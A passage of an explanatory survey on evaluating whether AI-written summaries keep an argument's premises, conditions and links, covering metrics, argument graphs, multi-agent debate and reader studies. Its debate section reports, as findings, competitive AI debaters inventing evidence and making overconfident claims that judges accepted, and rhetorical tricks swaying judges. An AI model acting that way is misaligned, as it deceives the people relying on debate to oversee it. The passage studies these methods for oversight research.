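so a single loss reduces it to zero. Their benchmark has 4,102 cases in which a model shortens a text, averaging about 3,100 tokens (words or parts of words), while keeping everything needed to answer a question. In 1,364 of the cases, the answer depends on a chain of facts, one of which holds only under a stated condition. The prompts told the models to keep such conditions and showed them examples.

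| Model | Kept the condition | Kept the condition and every fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.2% | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.1% | 37.0% |

These models are newer than the ones Elaraby and Litman tested, but they still lost part of the chain in at least 29% of cases. When larger models failed, they tended to lose fewer statements. In 991 cases that all four sizes of Gemma 4 failed, the smallest model missed exactly one statement 15.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the largest. An averaged score would make many of the largest model's failures look minor, because a five-statement chain with one statement missing still scores 0.8.

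All-or-nothing scores are also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 93% of individual decisions. If it wrongly rejected 7% of the statements that the summaries kept, it would fail about a quarter of intact four-statement chains (1 − 0.93⁴). So the models may have done somewhat better than the table shows.

The chains in this benchmark lead to answers such as names and places, and nobody offers them as arguments. The score would also be too strict for convergent premises, since an argument can lose one and keep its other support. If an argument has both linked and convergent premises, a checker could multiply the scores within each linked group and report each group separately. The rule, the filter and the inspection would be one group, and a record of ten years without illness would be another.

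### Summaries of many people's arguments

Some summaries condense hundreds of short arguments from different people, such as replies to a public consultation, into a list of main points. Researchers call this key point analysis. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, score such a list on two properties:

- Coverage is the share of the points in a human-written reference list that the new list includes.
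- Redundancy is the share of the new list that repeats points already on it.

They need both, because a long list of overlapping points can reach high coverage. Suppose that 200 villagers write in favour of a lead test and a person condenses their letters into five points. A model produces four points, which cover three of those five, and two of the four say the same thing. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and redundancy is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The combined score gives coverage twice the weight:

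⅔ × 0.6 + ⅓ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.65

Older methods measure coverage by similarity. One finds the most similar generated point for each reference point and averages the similarities. Another counts a reference point as covered if a trained classifier scores its best match above a threshold. Altemeyer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the covered points ten times and averaged the results. They compared all three methods with the average judgment of four annotators on 126 generated points.

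| Method | Best correlation with human coverage scores |
|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.265 |
| Classifier with a threshold | 0.541 |
| Counting by GPT-4o-mini | 0.767 |

For redundancy, the correlation between the model's counts and the average of the four annotators reached 0.852. The annotators' correlations with each other averaged about 0.7 for both properties. An average of four people is steadier than any one of them and so easier to match, which means the higher figure doesn't show that the model judges better than a person.

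A coverage score can be no more reliable than the reference list it is based on. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, examined the reference lists in the dataset that Altemeyer's team used for this comparison. When asked to keep only the points needed to express every distinct idea, annotators kept 52.5% of the points in these lists and 95.2% of the points in lists written by a language model. A concise list can therefore lose marks for leaving out duplicates.

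But the annotators' idea of a duplicate may not suit someone checking an argument. One reference list gave five reasons for making childhood vaccination mandatory. An annotator kept "Child vaccination saves lives" and a point about children's suffering, but treated "necessary to protect others" as a repetition of the first. Those two points support different conclusions, because saving the lives of vaccinated children is a reason to offer vaccines, while protecting other people is a reason to require them. A redundancy score based on this annotator's choice would favour a list that had dropped the premise about other people.

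### Strength of support in a debate

A list of points also leaves out who answered whom. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, keep that information by turning a debate and its summary into two graphs. Both graphs include each provision of the resolution under debate. Sentences from the speeches in one graph, and from the summary in the other, support or attack a provision or one another. The researchers can use these shared provisions to compare the support for each one without matching individual speeches.

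Every argument starts with a base strength between 0 and 1. The researchers gave provisions 0.5, the midpoint, and all other arguments 0.2. A rule called DF-QuAD then works up the graph:

1. Combine the strengths of an argument's supporters into one number, *V*⁺. Two strengths *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*, and any further ones join in the same way. Do the same for its attackers to get *V*⁻.
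2. If the attackers are at least as strong, the argument's base strength *v* falls to *v* − *v*(*V*⁻ − *V*⁺).
3. If the supporters are stronger, it rises to *v* + (1 − *v*)(*V*⁺ − *V*⁻).

If a provision has one supporter and three attackers, with no supporters or attackers of their own, the supporter gives *V*⁺ = 0.2 and the attackers give *V*⁻ = 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The provision's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.288 = 0.356, which means net opposition. A summary that mentions only the supporter raises the strength to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, which means net support, even though every sentence in the summary may be true.

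Cunningham and colleagues define five metrics, which give these results for the example:

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argument relevance | Share of arguments with a path to some provision | 1.00 in the debate and the summary |
| Pro-con ratio | Share of a provision's arguments that count in its favour | 0.25 in the debate, 1.00 in the summary |
| D-preferability-consistency | Share of provisions that stay acceptable or stay unacceptable | 0 |
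| Balance-consistency | Share of provisions that keep net support or net opposition | 0 |
| ε-accuracy | Share of provisions whose strength changes by at most ε, here 0.1 | 0 |

For the pro-con ratio, an attack on an attacker counts in the provision's favour. A provision is acceptable if it belongs to a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that counter every attack from outside the set. The single supporter counters none of the three attacks, so the provision is unacceptable in the debate. It is acceptable in the summary because nothing attacks it there.

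### Two European Parliament debates

The researchers applied the metrics to summaries of two debates from 2006–2008, written by a Claude Sonnet model and the smaller Claude Haiku.

| Metric | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Balance-consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
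| ε-accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The summaries had nearly the same BERTScore, and Haiku scored best on entailment in the first debate. Sonnet scored best on the two strength-based metrics in both debates, but even its summaries kept the balance for only about a quarter of the provisions in one debate and half in the other. D-preferability-consistency was 1.00 throughout, but only because no provision was acceptable in any of the graphs.

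The researchers looked more closely at provision 15 of the second debate, which called for the EU to continue its Better Regulation programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The graph of Haiku's summary has three arguments directly for the provision and one against, while Sonnet's has five for and six against, including complaints that the report would weaken social protection. So Haiku's summary made a contested provision look widely supported.

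### How much of the distortion is extraction error?

The metrics compare graphs that a language model extracted, so a mistake in extraction can look like a fault in the summary. The model labels every pair of arguments as support, attack or neither. Claude Haiku 4.5, which built the graphs, was correct on 68% of 481 annotated pairs. The larger Sonnet 4.5 reached 74%, but the researchers chose Haiku as a compromise between cost and performance. People find the task hard too, with annotators agreeing on 76.6% of the pairs and a kappa between 0.30 and 0.54.

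A few mistakes can matter a lot when a provision has few arguments. In the example with one supporter and three attackers, mislabeling one attack as support raises the strength from 0.356 to 0.5. A second such mistake raises it to 0.644, which is higher than in the one-sided summary. With 68% accuracy and independent mistakes, the model would label all four links correctly only 21% of the time.

The same model built both graphs, so some of its mistakes may cancel out. But it linked some sentences that have little to do with each other. For example, it labelled a sentence about investing in education, research and innovation as support for the Better Regulation programme.

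The two graphs also follow different rules. Two sentences in the summary can support each other, but two speeches in the debate can't, because a speech can support or attack only earlier ones. Under DF-QuAD, two sentences with a base strength of 0.2 that support each other rise almost to 1, and either could then raise an otherwise unopposed provision almost to 1. This may have affected provision 15. Its three supporters and one attacker in Haiku's summary would give it a strength of only 0.644 if they stayed at their base strengths, so the rest of its 0.89 comes from links among the summary's other sentences.

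The size of the debate also affects a provision's strength. With 40 supporters and 20 attackers at 0.2 each, a provision has a strength of only 0.506, because both sides' combined strengths are close to 1. A summary with four supporters and two attackers keeps the two-to-one ratio but gives 0.615, which is too far from 0.506 to count as accurate. Many of the published strengths for the original debate are close to 0.5, where even a tiny shift can count as a change of balance. Sonnet's summary failed on provision 15 because the strength moved from 0.47 to 0.54.

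For these reasons, the metrics may overstate the distortion. Some of it is still real, because Haiku's summary left out criticism from the debate that Sonnet's included. Sonnet also stayed ahead on both strength metrics when the researchers changed the base strength from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.25. To estimate the extraction error, they could score a careful human summary the same way, or extract the same debate twice and compare the two graphs.

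### A single author's reasoning

Balance metrics suit debates, where many arguments bear on a proposal independently. They work less well for one author's chain of reasoning, because DF-QuAD treats all premises as convergent. Suppose the water notice's rule, filter premise and inspection premise each have a strength of 0.2 and the conclusion starts at 0.5. The conclusion rises to 0.744 with all three, and to 0.68 without the filter premise. That difference is within the tolerance of 0.1 and the conclusion still has net support, so a summary that omitted the filter premise would pass both strength tests even though its argument is broken.

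Entering the linked premises as one argument would avoid the false impression that they give independent support, but then the graph couldn't show that one of them was missing. The villager's objection is to an inference, and this kind of graph can't show an attack on an inference. If the objection is entered as an attack on the conclusion instead, it lowers the conclusion's strength from 0.744 to 0.644, so a summary that omitted it would still be just within the tolerance.

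### Scoring the links

Coverage scores have a different weakness, because they credit a summary for containing the premises even if it misstates what they support. Some methods for comparing argument graphs also check the links between statements. *Multi-Task and Multi-Corpora Training Strategies to Enhance Argumentative Sentence Linking Performance* (2021) uses one to test an argument mining system against human annotation. For each statement, the method collects the statement itself and every statement that leads to it, directly or through others. A statement counts as matched only if that set is the same in both graphs, and the score is the share of matched statements.

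Nobody seems to have used this method on summaries, but it is easy to try on the rule, two premises and conclusion in the water notice. The reversed summary below gives the rule, followed by "The water is safe, so the filter must be changed monthly and the intake must have been clear at the last inspection."

| Summary | Average coverage | All-or-nothing | Matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the argument | 1 | 1 | 1 |
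| Drops the inspection | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverses the inference | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last column shows the reversal. But this score doesn't distinguish linked premises from convergent ones. In a long chain, losing one minor premise at the bottom would also change the set for every statement above it.

*Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs* (2020) checks whether the same pairs of statements are connected in both graphs but ignores the direction of the link, so "A, therefore B" matches "B, therefore A". It also pairs statements by their spelling, which wouldn't work for a summary that paraphrases. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) offers a better method, which pairs clauses that entail each other. "The water is safe" would not match "The water is probably safe", because the first entails the second but the second does not entail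 the first. When the same work used a language model to compare whole arguments instead, the model connected 98.5% of all possible pairs, including arguments on opposite sides.

Some summary metrics have a category for faulty links. *FineSurE* (2024) prompts a model to look for a "linking error", such as a wrong causal link or order of events. This could catch the reversed inference, but the model checks the summary one sentence at a time, so it has no reason to look for links that the summary leaves out.

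The work that comes closest to testing an inference is by Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They check whether a text supports its own claims:

1. Split the text into segments.
2. For each segment, have a language model judge whether sets of earlier segments jointly entail it, make it plausible, contradict it or do neither.
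3. Work backward from each segment. It counts as supported if at least one set supports it and every member of that set is itself supported, all the way back to the information given at the start.

The second step evaluates a set of segments as a whole, so it allows for linked premises. Kohli and colleagues tried the method on 305 steps of medical reasoning that physicians had labelled. The researchers report that it was more reliable than LLM judges that simply rated each step. Those judges caught only 4% to 41% of the problematic steps.

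A checker could test a summary by running this method on both texts and seeing whether any conclusion supported in the source is unsupported in the summary. Texts that put the conclusion first would need reordering, since the method looks for premises only in earlier segments. The check might also miss the loss of the filter premise if a lenient model rates "the water is safe" as plausible based on the inspection alone.

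Judging the summary and its source side by side may also help. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of AI-written research reports using graphs of each report's claims, conditions and support relations. On 119 revisions designed to test whether a method detects changes in quality, this approach reached an F1 score of 64.2%, compared with 37.8% for scoring each report separately. The study didn't compare summaries with their sources, where one text is much shorter than the other.

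All of these methods depend on a model's ability to tell whether a link is present. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, tested a similar ability with causal links. They gave language models diagrams of how a fictional patient's symptoms of post-traumatic stress influence one another, and had them write a case description from each. Another model, which hadn't seen the diagrams, then read the descriptions and reported 75% of the links that were in the diagrams, but also 35% of the possible links that weren't. Some of the extra links may have been in the descriptions, but a model can also infer a link just because a text mentions both ends of it. A checker who asks a model whether a summary keeps an inference should therefore also ask it to quote the words that express the link.

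## Does debate between AI models expose distortions?

Debate can expose errors that a single model overlooks, but it also raises more false alarms, and it can do worse than a single model when the debaters only try to win. In the basic design, one model defends a summary, another attacks it, and a judge, either a person or a third model, decides. The method assumes that an error is easier to confirm once someone has pointed to it. For example, a judge may see nothing wrong with "The water is safe, so the filter must be changed monthly." If the attacker objects that the committee's notice uses the filter as a reason for calling the water safe, the judge only has to compare two sentences.

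### From debate to written critiques

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In its experiments, debaters helped a limited judge classify an image by revealing information about it. Irving and his coauthors hoped that a model trained to win debates would learn to avoid claims its opponent could refute. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

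In a simpler design, one model criticizes the text and none defends it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of short summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a model wrote that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

To test whether critiques help, the researchers had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then looked for problems, and found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with eight critiques from the model. The writers of the flawed summaries considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the critiques didn't simply lead people to accept bad objections.

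Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, so they may help a checker find a lost premise. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. They were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so a careful checker might gain less from the critiques.

### How MADISSE works

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, applied debate to the faithfulness of summaries. They had noticed that a model can often find an error it would otherwise miss if someone tells it that the summary is unfaithful. Their system, MADISSE, makes use of this:

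1. Four agents, all running on the same language model, receive the source and the summary. They also receive an invented discussion in which two of them have called the summary faithful and two have called it unfaithful.
2. Each agent gives a verdict and an explanation. In later rounds it sees the others' arguments and can answer them or change its verdict. The debate ends when all four agree, or after three rounds.
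3. If they still disagree, several adjudicators read the final arguments, each in a different order, and the majority verdict counts.

The table shows balanced accuracy with Llama 3 70B, where guessing would score 50.

| Dataset | Single model | Debate without assigned positions | MADISSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings (MeetingBank) | 68.2 | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| Interviews (MediaSum) | 56.2 | 63.1 | 66.6 |
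| News, several sentences (CNN) | 60.2 | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| News, one sentence (XSum) | 68.1 | 70.2 | 75.1 |

When the models were not assigned positions, debate brought almost no gain on two datasets, a small gain on XSum and a larger one on MediaSum. Much of the MediaSum gain may come from asking the model more than once, since a single model asked several times scored 61.1 there by majority answer, without any debate.

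The assigned positions also made the agents more suspicious of correct summaries. On MeetingBank, the share of unfaithful summaries that the system missed fell from 57% to 27%, but false alarms rose from 6.5% to 25%. For the 266 summaries in the dataset, those rates correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Method | Unfaithful summaries caught, of 98 | Faithful summaries rejected, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
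| Single model | 42 | 11 |
| MADISSE | 72 | 42 |
| Majority of three separate MADISSE debates | 66 | 21 |

About four in five of the single model's rejections were right, compared with fewer than two in three for MADISSE. Running three debates halves the false alarms and keeps most of the gain in errors caught, but takes about three times as much computation. MADISSE's advantage also depends on which model is used. With GPT-4o-mini on XSum, repeated questioning scored 74.6 and MADISSE scored 72.9.

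MADISSE can't check for omissions, because under its agents' instructions, leaving out details, even crucial ones, doesn't make a summary inconsistent with its source. An agent that objected to the missing caveat on lead would be violating those instructions. Koupaee and colleagues suspect that some of the false alarms came from agents that did object to missing context or detail. A few of those false alarms might be useful to someone checking an argument.

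### Sentences that can be judged either way

Some disagreements in these debates have no correct answer. Koupaee and colleagues call a summary sentence ambiguous if it is faithful under one reasonable interpretation but not under another. Linguists examined 770 sentences from the MeetingBank summaries, and two experts settled each case. They judged 131, or 17%, to be ambiguous.

According to the paper, 29% of the ambiguous sentences involved implicit reasoning. In one of its examples, the source says a town's street festival takes place on 2 and 3 February, and the summary says some streets will be closed on those days. A reader can defend this as an obvious deduction or reject it because the source never mentions closures.

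The 29% is uncertain, since a more detailed count in the same paper puts 60 of 155 labels, or 39%, under implicit reasoning. Some sentences in other categories also depend on an inference. In another of the paper's examples, a city report describes a parking shortage in one section and plans for a new garage in another, and the summary says the city is building the garage *because* of the shortage. The paper classifies this as a problem of context.

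So a checker can't always answer yes or no when asked whether a summary preserved an inference. Suppose a summary of the water notice says, "The water is safe because the intake has stayed clear since the last inspection." The committee never wrote that, but its argument depends on something like it. A checker who supplies the implicit premise will call the sentence faithful, while one who keeps to the text will call it an addition. A more informative verdict would be "faithful if the committee assumes that the intake stays clear between inspections".

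Debate can help to find such cases. Koupaee and colleagues tested several ways of detecting ambiguous sentences, again with 50 as the score for guessing:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask for a faithfulness verdict 41 times and look for a near-even split | 52.0 |
| Give a model the list of ambiguity types | 59.3 |
| Look for debates in which no agent changed its position | 66.1 |
| Give a model the list and the arguments from the debate | 71.4 |

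The arguments were a fairly informative sign of ambiguity, while a single model's wavering was almost useless. But the standard for ambiguity is itself shaky, since the linguists' agreement on which sentences were ambiguous was only about 0.40 (kappa) before the two experts stepped in. All the systems agreed better with the human faithfulness labels once the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences. Doing the same when checking arguments would remove many of the inferences that most need attention.

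### When the judge can't read the source

A lay reader who has only the summary can't see what it leaves out. Michael and colleagues put judges in a similar position by having them choose between two answers to a hard question about a science fiction story they weren't allowed to read. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could reveal short quotations, which the system marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard from one adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human speakers.

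| Speakers | Judge's accuracy after debate | Judge's accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate helped the judges when the debaters were people, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 debated. GPT-4 offered fewer quotations and often repeated them. The human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges were not simply reading it in pieces.

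The mistakes show why an opponent helps. In 52% of the wrong judgments with one human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, but in 46% of the wrong judgments after human debates, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. These percentages are rough because each condition had only about 25 wrong judgments.

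Later work tested models as debaters in the same kind of setting. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that judges without access to the story were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a small but significant gain in judge accuracy from training models to win. It also explains that a single speaker is less useful because the judge doesn't learn how strong the other answer is and can't compare the arguments side by side, and because there is no opponent to expose misleading tactics.

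A summary without a critic has the same weaknesses as a single adviser, but the comparison is imperfect. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the experiments showing debate's advantage required the single adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Few summarizers try to mislead that often. But the judges could question their adviser, which a reader of a printed summary can't do.

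### When the judge has the source

The evidence for debate is weaker when the judge has both texts, as a person checking a summary usually does. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who could look at the passage for a limited time were no more accurate when they read arguments and counterarguments than when they read no arguments. Some of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments may therefore come from debaters finding evidence, which matters less when the judge can look it up.

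In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to identify when debate still helps. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's F1 score was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with the defence alone for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

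In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The experiments covered only five pairs, so this pattern is still a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on summaries. An easy precaution is to first give the critic and the judge some summaries with planted errors and see whether the critic finds more of them than the judge does. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit in these experiments, so one independent critique may be enough.

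Debate can also do harm. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) had models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. One of the three tasks was to check whether evidence supported a claim, which is close to checking a summary. In competitive debates, each debater had to defend an assigned verdict. In collaborative ones, the debaters had to back their points with exact quotations, add evidence the other had missed and concede points that were correct. The table gives average F2 scores, which resemble F1 but put more weight on finding every mistake. GPT-4o-mini was both a debater and the judge.

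| Other debater | GPT-4o-mini alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |

The competitive debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, which the judge often accepted. MADISSE also assigns positions but lets its agents change them, which may be why it avoided a similar failure. But Chen and colleagues found that a strong model paired with a weaker one sometimes gave up a correct verdict to reach agreement.

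### Do judges reward persuasiveness?

The main objection to debate is that the judge may choose the better speaker over the better case. Khan's team found evidence against this, since persuasive debaters helped judges find the truth. This could happen if true claims are easier to argue persuasively. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some indirect support, since models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. But the debates were about subjective questions, so the study couldn't measure whether judges reached correct answers.

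*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the objection. The researchers showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories, in which one side argued that the culprit was guilty and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one language model. They also couldn't establish an effect for any single trick.

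In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found mixed evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters in debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges were led to start with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but still not far above guessing. A single adviser brought no improvement.

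Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, but the opposite was true in more varied panels.

Someone checking a summary can limit the role of rhetoric more easily than these judges could. The checker has both the original and the summary, and can ignore any claim the debaters don't support with a quotation. This works well for altered wording but is harder to apply to an omission, because the summary contains nothing to quote.

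### A debate about omissions

A debate could still be designed to look for omissions:

1. The attacker names the most important premise, condition, caveat or objection that the summary lacks, and quotes it from the source.
2. The defender either quotes words in the summary that express it, or argues that the summary can do without it.
3. The judge decides whether the conclusion still follows from what remains, with the same strength and scope.
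4. If the attacker wins, someone restores the missing statement and the debate starts again. It ends when the attacker's best candidate fails.

Asking for one omission at a time discourages long lists of trivial complaints. Suppose a summary keeps the committee's rule, both premises and the conclusion, but drops the caveat and the villager's objection about algae. The attacker quotes the caveat, "Lead was not tested for." The defender replies that none of the premises mentions lead and that the conclusion follows without the caveat. The judge should side with the attacker, because the caveat limits what "safe" covers. In the next round the attacker would name the villager's objection. If the most important omission left after that were the inspector's name, the defender would win.

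Nobody seems to have published a test of such a two-sided debate, but related studies suggest where it might fail. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, separates the question of whether a statement belongs in the summary from whether the summary contains it. The defender's two possible replies correspond to these questions, and models have trouble with both.

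In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice what a text lacks. They made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often an LLM judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt or taking several votes didn't solve the problem.

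Listing the facts in the source first and then checking the note for each one helped detect omissions. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. So an attacker in a debate should work through a list of the source's premises and caveats instead of answering an open question about what is missing. Even then, it would probably overlook many omissions, especially when the summary mentions the missing point indirectly elsewhere.

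An attacker can also wrongly claim that a summary leaves something out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes 37 cases in which AI reviewers of scientific papers complained that information was missing although the paper contained it. The defender can answer this mistake by quoting the summary, which is usually short enough to search in full.

It is harder to judge whether a missing statement matters. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. With a written rubric, it was 0.66, although that comparison also used different models and a different set of details. A judge in an omission debate would need a similar rubric, with separate questions about whether omitting the statement stops the conclusion from following, makes it seem more certain or makes it seem to cover more cases.

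## Do readers come away with the same argument?

Metrics, argument graphs and debates all compare a summary with its source, so they can show what a reader could learn from the summary but don't measure what readers actually learn. A summary of the water notice may state that nobody tested for lead, and a hurried villager may still remember only that the water is safe. A plumber who reads a summary without that caveat may think of lead anyway, from experience with old pipes. A check on the text would pass the first summary and fail the second, even though the plumber ends up with a more accurate view than the villager.

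### How readers interpret generics

The same sentence can seem broader to one reader than to another. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues tested this in *Generics in science communication* (2026), using generics such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." They compared 192 laypeople with 240 people who had postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of answers from each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

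Each participant rated 18 one-sentence research findings on five-point scales. One scale measured how broadly the finding applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each finding appeared as a generic for some participants, in the past tense for others, and with a hedge such as "might" for the rest. The table shows how much each group's breadth ratings differed from laypeople's. The past-tense column combines two of the study's estimates.

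| Group | Generic | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.81 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.72 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.81 |

Laypeople rated generics as applying more broadly than the specialists did, by a third to half a point. The gap was wider for past-tense sentences, because specialists lowered their ratings much more than laypeople did. So a summarizer who writes "the drug lowered blood pressure" preserves the source's scope, but lay readers may still apply the finding well beyond the people in the trial.

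The chatbots rated both breadth and credibility higher than laypeople did, which may help explain why models so often overgeneralize in summaries. This difference also makes them doubtful substitutes for lay readers in a test of understanding.

Participants saw each sentence without context, and context might have changed their ratings. The scale doesn't separate how broad a claim sounds from how broadly the reader believes it applies. Someone can think the sentence about statins sounds like it covers everyone without believing that it does. Experts from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople in how they rated generics, though the study included only 39 of these experts. If that result holds up, a checker with a doctorate in another subject may read a summary much as a layperson would.

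### Preferring a text and understanding it

The easiest check is to ask readers which version they understand better. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) asked readers from other scientific and technical fields to compare expert-written summaries of computational linguistics papers with versions simplified by GPT-4o-mini. In 73 of 92 judgments, readers said the simplified version made the paper's main objective easier to understand, but nobody tested whether they had understood it.

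In one of the published examples, the original summary describes some information in a computational dictionary as "not suitable to use in generation directly", which means that a program can't use it as it stands to produce sentences. The simplified version reads "it is not easy to use them for creating new sentences directly." This is easier to read, but it changes the meaning from unsuitable to merely difficult. The expert who edited the text changed it back to "not directly suitable".

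The editors had instructions to preserve the strength and scope of claims, and they completed 47 of the 92 summaries. The study has no count of how many simplifications changed the meaning. Readers didn't see the edited versions, so it is unclear whether the corrections made the text harder to follow.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) showed 150 lay readers plain-language summaries of biomedical abstracts, some written by people and some by a language model. The readers rated the two kinds about equally, but they answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human-written ones. Still, higher ratings went with slightly better answers. The data are noisy, because the main comparison used all 1,346 responses, and only 459 of them passed the researchers' stricter checks on attention and speed.

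The same study tested ten automatic metrics, and only one, which works by question answering, significantly predicted comprehension. ROUGE and BERTScore did not.

A newer model did better in *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026). Fifty lay readers each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews, then questioned a chatbot about three other reviews and read summaries that GPT-5.2 had tailored to their questions. They understood the tailored summaries better, but the chatbot conversations may have taught them something beforehand. Practice could also have helped, since everyone read the expert-written summaries first. Tailoring brought risks too, including invented content and summaries that reinforced a reader's existing biases.

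This team's way of writing questions is reasonable for general health information but would cause problems in a test of arguments. GPT-4o wrote ten questions for each abstract, some about recall and some about deeper understanding, and medical annotators chose four. Every question had to be answerable from the plain-language summary, and the annotators left out methodological details. Questions based on a summary can't show what it omits, and a methodological detail, such as a trial's two-week length, may be the best reason to doubt the conclusion. To test whether a summary keeps the original argument, the questions should come from the source.

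### The easiness effect

Simpler wording can also make readers trust their own judgment more. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave lay readers short texts that argued for medical claims. Some versions were full of technical terms, while others put those terms into familiar words. The group's later paper *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes the result, called the easiness effect. People who read the easier versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own verdicts and felt less need to consult an expert.

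A 2017 study by Scharrer's team found the same pattern with real articles for lay and expert audiences. The researchers suggest, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, that simplified accounts can make readers feel they already have a fairly complete picture. Such readers would be less likely to notice a missing premise, because they have little reason to look for one.

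Easier texts aren't always more persuasive. In the 2021 paper, 43 German students who strongly believed that people cause climate change were persuaded more by easier texts only when the claim fitted that belief. So simplifying an argument may increase its persuasiveness most among readers who already agree with it. Some other studies have found that references and details of method make a text more credible.

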